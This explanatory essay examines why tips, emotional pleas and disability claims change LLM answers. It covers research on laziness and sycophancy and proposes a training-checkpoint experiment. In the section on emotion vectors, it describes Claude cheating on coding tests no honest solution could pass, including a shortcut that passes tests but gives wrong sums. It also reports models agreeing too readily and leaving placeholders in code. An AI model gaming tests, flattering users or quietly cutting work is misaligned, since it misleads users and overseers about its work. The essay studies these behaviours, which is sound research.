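Among the sentences written by GPT-4o mini, anger lowered the toxicity score most, by 1.9%, compared with 1.3% for joy and encouragement, so the result does not favour positive wording in particular. By Patel and colleagues' description, GPT-4o mini rated each prompt with and without the added sentence. If it rated the prompts and not the answers, the scores show only that it rates a toxic text as slightly milder when another sentence is attached.

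The sycophancy test used requests for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the emotional prompt or the plain one had produced more positive feedback. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

| Added sentences | Arguments | Maths | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, written by GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Encouragement, written by people | 53% | 48% | 39% |
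| Joy, written by GPT-4o mini | 66% | 52% | 60% |
| Joy, written by people | 61% | 57% | 46% |

The encouraging sentences that GPT-4o mini wrote made its feedback more positive on all three kinds of text, most of all on maths, where a solution is either right or wrong. The sentences that people wrote did not do this consistently. There were only a few of them for each emotion, and Patel and colleagues did no significance tests. Positive feedback is also not necessarily wrong, since the solution or poem may deserve it.

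The study's accuracy questions may better test whether a model accepts a user's mistakes. In one, the user asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and suggests nitrogen, when the answer is hydrogen. If the other questions were similar, a model that agreed too readily would have been less accurate with the positive sentences, and GPT-4o mini was not. The study is therefore better evidence that some encouraging prompts produce kinder feedback than that they make a model accept errors. EmotionPrompt's "completely safe" answer about watermelon seeds showed a different risk, unjustified certainty.

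A dramatic consequence can also make the work worse. In another part of their experiment, Zhou and Ackerman promised that a winning entry would fund a harmful cause. Some models refused. Even with refusals excluded, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without any promise. A user who invents high stakes is therefore better off avoiding any that make the request sound dangerous.

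None of these experiments included a disability claim, so its side effects can only be inferred. If the claim works because the model uses it to infer what kind of answer the user needs, it may change more than how complete the code is. A user who falsely claims to be blind might get a description instead of a diagram, and one who invents an emergency might get safety advice before the program. If the chatbot remembers personal details between conversations, a false claim could keep affecting answers to unrelated questions until the user deletes it.

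## What the effects suggest about post-training

In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, models did better when the prompt told them to perform well, but not when it promised an outcome they seemed to favour. Wording apparently mattered more than reward, but that doesn't explain why models respond to either. There are at least five possible explanations for the effects of tips and pleas. The added sentence may contain an ordinary instruction. The model may imitate people who are paid or in a hurry. Preference training may have taught it which answers suit which users. Emotional wording may activate internal representations of emotion. A change of tone may set off extra reasoning. Several could be true at once, but they differ on which sentences should work and when in training the effect should appear.

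### An instruction inside the offer

Vogel offered tips for "a perfect solution", and Salinas and Morstatter offered them for "a perfect response". If any improvement comes from those words alone, a $1 offer should help as much as a $1,000 one, the same words should help without any money, and money should not help without them.

The Llama 2 7B results partly fit the idea of a hidden instruction, since accuracy jumped with the $1 offer and hardly rose further with $10. But all three Llama models then got worse as the offer rose to $1,000, which that idea can't explain.

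Two later studies come closer to separating the effect of the money from that of the instruction. Belotti and colleagues told the models to solve each task "as accurately as possible" even when the prompt didn't mention money. The bonus for correct answers therefore added little except the money, and it made no difference to accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman changed the instruction but kept the reward the same. Both versions of their prompt promised that a winning entry would fund a treatment programme at a children's hospital, so the reward can't explain why entries were better when the prompt included a call to perform well.

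GPT-4 Turbo's behavior is harder to explain this way. Gauthier found that direct requests to write all the code didn't help on his tasks, so a vaguer request inside a tip offer shouldn't have helped either. The effect of encouraging sentences is also hard to explain this way, since "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth" doesn't ask for anything in particular.

### Imitation of people who are paid or in a hurry

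A language model first learns from text that people wrote. If people write more for customers who pay more, a model could learn to give longer answers to prompts that offer money. The winter break hypothesis was another version of this idea. If imitation is the cause, larger sums should produce longer answers, and the effect should exist before post-training.

Some evidence suggests that people do write this way. Chen, Ho and Kim (2008), in *Knowledge Market Design*, studied Google Answers, where users paid researchers $2 to $200 for an answer. In 2005 they posted 100 real library questions under four offers: $20, $30, $20 with a promised $10 tip, and $20 with a $10 tip if the answer was satisfactory. They analysed 75 of the answers and 125 from the site's archive, and eight trained raters graded each one. The table gives their estimates of the effect on length, with approximate 95% margins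 of error.

| Answers | Extra words per dollar of price | Extra words per dollar of tip |
|---|---|---|
| 75 from the experiment | 7 ± 45 | 17 ± 41 |
| 125 from the archive | 13 ± 5 | 26 ± 38 |
| All 200 | 13 ± 4 | 27 ± 27 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that a higher price bought a longer answer but not a better one. Word count was a reasonable sign of effort, since it had a correlation of 0.64 with the working time that 14 of the researchers reported. But the effect of price on length comes from the archive, where users chose their own prices, and someone with a complicated question may both offer more and need a longer answer. In the experiment, where Chen and colleagues set the prices, the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Promised tips had no significant effect on quality, and their effect on length fell just short of significance even with all 200 answers.

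All of this evidence is about people, and at most it shows that some text exists from which a model could learn to connect price with length. Promised tips would have been rare in that text, because as far as Chen and colleagues knew, nobody had offered one on the site before their experiment.

Models imitate the way people talk about motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked people how motivated a typical person would be to do each of 60 tasks, and the models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with these judgements at 0.47. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, and one attributed its reluctance to count to a billion to the task's "repetitive and time-intensive nature". When choosing between two tasks, the models picked a task more often if it came with a $1,000 reward.

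The models' actual work was less like that of paid people. Four of the five models gave shorter answers when offered the reward. However, on every model except Llama 3.1, answers were rated higher for effort and performance with a threatened loss than with the reward. This pattern resembles the human tendency to care more about losses than equal gains. Belotti and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether training on human text makes offers of money affect a model's performance, and they found no sign that it does.

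Telling a model that it is an excellent writer may get it to imitate good writing more effectively than offering it payment. Zhou and Ackerman ended some prompts by telling the model that it was a "world-class" essayist or translator, and others by calling it a "skilled" one. The world-class entries won 61% of comparisons overall and 74% for essays. A model can learn how excellent essays differ from competent ones by reading them, but the fee for an essay rarely appears alongside the text.

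### What raters and reward models prefer

People favoured longer answers before anyone trained chatbots on their judgements. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 study of Yahoo! Answers by Adamic and colleagues, who used length alone to predict which answer a user would choose as best and were right about 62% of the time. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues reported the same tendency in the datasets developers use for preference training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality because longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones.

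Later measurements are mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language models acting as judges preferred verbose answers 60.1% of the time and structured answers, such as ones with lists, 89.5% of the time. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest answer won on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length had no connection with the score. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which is fair, but its results still show a moderate preference for longer answers.

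Some reward models favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the right solution to a school maths problem over a wrong one. Four of them did better when the right solution was concise, by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. The fifth, DeBERTa, succeeded 49.5% of the time when the right solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five language models used as judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five were good at spotting missing content, picking a complete answer over a cut-off version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

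So how could such preferences set a default that a user's words can shift? In the usual mathematical description of preference training, the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward, and β determines how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose β is 1 and a complete answer and a lazy one start out equally likely. If the complete answer earns one more point of reward, the odds in its favour become *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model gives it 73% of the time. If raters care more about completeness when the user can't type, and the advantage grows to three points, the model gives the complete answer 95% of the time. A promised tip gives raters no reason to change how they judge the two answers, so the share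 would stay at 73%.

These numbers are invented, but on this account a disability claim is relevant information and a tip is not. That fits Belotti and colleagues' experiment, in which a cash bonus had no effect. The account also predicts that a disability claim makes answers more complete. This is untested, because the one completeness test that included such a claim combined it with a tip offer and a supposed trauma. There is anecdotal evidence against it, since the programmer who truthfully explained that another program would insert the code still got shortened files.

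Preference training could also accidentally teach a model to respond to tips. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) followed four models through post-training to see which features of a supplied text made them rely on it. Learning from example answers made all four sensitive to the same features. The models then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its effect depended on how the two answers in the pairs differed. For example, it strengthened Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to word overlap between the question and the text, while another model trained on different pairs lost that sensitivity. If the preferred answers to prompts about money were longer in some company's data, DPO might similarly teach a model to write more when offered a tip. That would explain why the effect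 of tips varies so much between models, but the same explanation could fit almost any result until somebody examines the pairs.

A preference for length also can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo was lazy, since that preference should have made its answers longer. The much stronger preference for structure may be more relevant. When Eric Hartford asked for a Kotlin program, he got a list of steps for writing it himself, and a rater who doesn't run the code might like a tidy list. Attempts to correct the length bias could also have had side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias alone pushes the training towards others. Without details of how OpenAI trained the model, both ideas are guesses.

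### Preference training and the EmotionPrompt gains

If preference training makes models sensitive to pleas, models that have had it should gain more from them. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the EmotionPrompt study, lists how developers trained each of its six models and how much each model gained. The table adds two other gains calculated from the same study. All gains are in percentage points on the Instruction Induction tasks with human-written prompts. Those for the best sentence are inflated because that sentence was chosen after scoring.

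| Model | Preference training | Best sentence, no worked examples | Average sentence, no worked examples | Best sentence, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | no | 9.58 | 5.65 | 6.22 |
| Llama 2 | yes | 6.00 | 2.49 | 4.09 |
| ChatGPT | yes | 4.32 | 1.65 | 3.84 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 0.85 | −1.79 | 5.00 |
| BLOOM | no | 0.51 | −3.72 | 5.16 |
| Flan-T5-Large | no | 0.28 | −2.32 | 2.27 |

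The gains show no clear link to preference training. Without worked examples, the best sentence raised scores by an average of 3.7 points for the three models with preference training and 3.5 for the three without it. With worked examples, the averages were 4.3 and 4.5. BLOOM also moved from fifth place to second when the prompts included examples, so its gain reflects the prompt as much as its training.

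Li and colleagues suggested that larger models may benefit more, but in the test behind that suggestion, BLOOM gained far less than Vicuna despite having about 13 times as many parameters. They also pointed out that Vicuna and Llama 2 gained different amounts although they have the same size and architecture, and they attributed the difference to training. Llama 2, which had preference training, gained less. Vicuna complicates the comparison because its developers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so it could have picked up ChatGPT's habits without any preference training of its own.

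Six models that differed this much could not settle the question. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so even if the three with preference training had ranked highest, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. According to the study, all six had also been trained on at least example answers, so it has no comparison with a model before post-training.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

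In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion concepts in the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each with a character who feels the emotion but never names it. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed some patterns that also appear in neutral text. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a list of numbers that represents the concept.

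The researchers could then add a vector to the activations while Claude worked, a method called *steering*, and see whether its behaviour changed. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is about 5% as large as a typical activation. In one experiment, Claude had to write code for seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so it could either admit this or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered against the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. With the "calm" vector, the same change in steering reduced cheating from about 65% to 10%.

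One of these cheats resembles a lazy answer. Claude had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers faster than ordinary Python code can. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time, and with the "desperate" vector at 0.05 it always cheated. In one example, it wrote a function that checked whether ten entries rose in equal steps, then used a formula instead of adding the numbers. The function would pass the tests but give a wrong total for a list with an irregular entry that the check missed. The transcript contained no obvious signs of desperation.

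Emotional prompts can activate these representations. For example, the "desperate" vector became active when a user wrote about 18 months of unemployment and an eviction notice. If this mechanism is behind the workarounds, their effect should depend on which emotion they express, and a desperate plea could lead to more shortcuts rather than fewer. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made Claude agree too readily with users, so encouragement might have a downside too.

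The evidence from ordinary prompts is weaker. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found little difference in accuracy between six emotions, but its questions gave models few chances to leave work out. WUJI's comparison of trust and threats went in the predicted direction, but the trust prompt also contained a debugging method. Steering changes the activations directly, whereas a plea is one sentence among everything the model reads. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. The effect of a plea at the top of a prompt might therefore fade over a few hundred lines of code, unless the model keeps referring back to it.

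These representations seem to come largely from the first stage of training. Claude's patterns of emotion activity before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training made "brooding" and "reflective" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. In this respect, the emotion account is a more detailed version of the imitation account, in which post-training adjusts what the model learned from human writing. The researchers stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything. "Lazy" is one of their 171 words, so steering with its vector during a long code-moving task would test the emotion account directly.

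### Tone as a trigger for extra reasoning

Dobariya and Kumar proposed in a May 2026 study that tone affects how much a model reasons. Some models adjust their hidden reasoning to how difficult a request appears. A threat might switch Gemini 2.5 Flash into its thinking mode, while a neutral question gets a quick answer. They suggested that threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score so much because it treats hostility as a possible attack and spends its reasoning on safety checks. They described these modes as speculative.

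Dobariya and Kumar's main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. A slower response may mean more reasoning, but it may also mean that Google's servers were busy. They also mention that Gemini 2.5 sends each token through only part of its network. That affects which parameters process the token, not how long the model reasons.

In the pair's July test, threats no longer helped Gemini 2.5 Flash once its hidden reasoning was turned off. This offers only weak support, because the prompts had also changed.

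The conjecture can also fit either result, because it attributes a higher score to extra thinking and a lower one to a safety mode. Counting hidden reasoning tokens would make it testable. If threats improve accuracy by triggering extra thinking, they should increase the token count, and the improvement should disappear when the tester limits reasoning to a fixed amount. A thinking mode can't explain the effects reported in 2023, because neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Llama 2 had one.

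### Why a diff format did more than pleas

Asking for unified diffs cut the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4 in Aider's test, while the combined plea lowered the overall score. Aider's explanation is that diffs are usually written for the program patch, which can't process informal instructions. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seemed to behave as if it were producing data rather than talking to a person. Its training data also included many diffs, because git displays changes this way by default.

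Writing for a program can't be the whole reason. Aider's search/replace blocks were also meant for a program. So were JSON and OpenAI's function calls, which made GPT-4 worse at editing. Code in JSON needs extra backslashes before quotation marks, and the model often got these wrong. The format's familiarity and simplicity probably mattered too, as did the instruction to rewrite whole functions instead of changing scattered lines. Without that instruction, editing errors rose by 30–50%.

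Imitation fits the result on diffs better than it fits the results on tips. The added lines in a published diff are normally real code, because the change would not work otherwise. A comment such as "include original method body" is more typical of a tutorial or a forum reply. Asking for a diff changes the kind of document the model is continuing, whereas offering a tip keeps it in a conversation, where it is normal to leave some of the work to the other person.

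The format also applies to every line, and small changes per line add up. Suppose, to simplify, that a model writing a 50-line function has a 0.3% chance at each line of slipping into a placeholder. The chance of at least one placeholder is

$$1-0.997^{50}\approx 14\%.$$

At 0.1% per line, it is about 5%. These figures are close to 12 and 4 tasks out of 89. The plus sign appears on every new line, while a plea appears once, before the code.

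Post-training could explain the same result. If GPT-4 Turbo learned to abbreviate from raters' preferences about chat answers, the habit might be weaker in a format that raters rarely saw. If imitation is responsible instead, the model should have left fewer placeholders in diffs than in other formats even before post-training.

### Running the same prompts before and after each stage

The most direct test would use an open model, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, whose developers have released a *checkpoint*, or saved copy, after each stage of training. A tester would give the same tasks to the base model, the version trained on example answers, the version after DPO and the final version, which was also trained on tasks that software can check. Any difference between neighbouring checkpoints would come from the stage between them, because everything else about the model stays the same.

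The tasks should be long enough to tempt a model to leave something out, such as copying a method or filling in a table of 15 rows. Each would come with a plain prompt and several additions: a tip offer, a request for a perfect answer without a tip, a disability claim, a desperate plea and a neutral sentence of the same length. The main measure would be *C*, the share of complete answers. The contribution of a stage to the effect of, say, a disability claim is then

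$$\left(C_{\text{after}}^{\text{claim}}-C_{\text{after}}^{\text{plain}}\right)-\left(C_{\text{before}}^{\text{claim}}-C_{\text{before}}^{\text{plain}}\right).$$

Subtracting the plain prompts matters because post-training will probably change completeness even without a workaround. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The request for perfection starts to work once the model has learned to follow instructions, with or without money |
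| Imitation of people | Tips and urgent pleas already affect the base model |
| Preference training | The disability claim becomes much more effective after DPO, and the tip doesn't |
| Emotion representations | The base model already responds differently to different emotions, and post-training shifts the pattern |
| Thinking mode | Effects appear only in versions trained to reason first, together with more reasoning |

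The base model is difficult to test because it may continue the question instead of answering it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compared the stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, addressed this by putting three worked examples in the base model's prompt. The paper used one version of the examples with lists and emphasis and one without, since a model copies formatting as well as content. In a test of laziness, the model would also copy the examples' length and completeness, so the tester would have to try both short and long examples and give every checkpoint the same ones.

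The experiment would also need many answers. It compares four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of answers per condition in the usual rule of thumb. If about half the answers are complete, detecting a contribution of 10 percentage points takes

$$n\approx 32\left(\frac{0.5}{0.10}\right)^2=800$$

answers for each prompt version at each checkpoint, or fewer if the analysis matches them by task. That is affordable with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

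Researchers have used this design for related questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran the same prompts on 13 checkpoints from five model families, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, to find when models start giving in to a user's suggested answer. Each question appeared once on its own and 80 times with a suggestion. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through the same stages, and *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used OLMo 3 checkpoints to study emotion concepts.

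Nobody appears to have published such a test with tips, pleas or disability claims. Nahum and colleagues left the origin of their models' motivational patterns for future work. They suspect that models learn about human motivation from ordinary text, and that later training shapes how models respond to expectations about AI. A result from OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 might not apply to GPT-4 Turbo, whose checkpoints OpenAI has not released.
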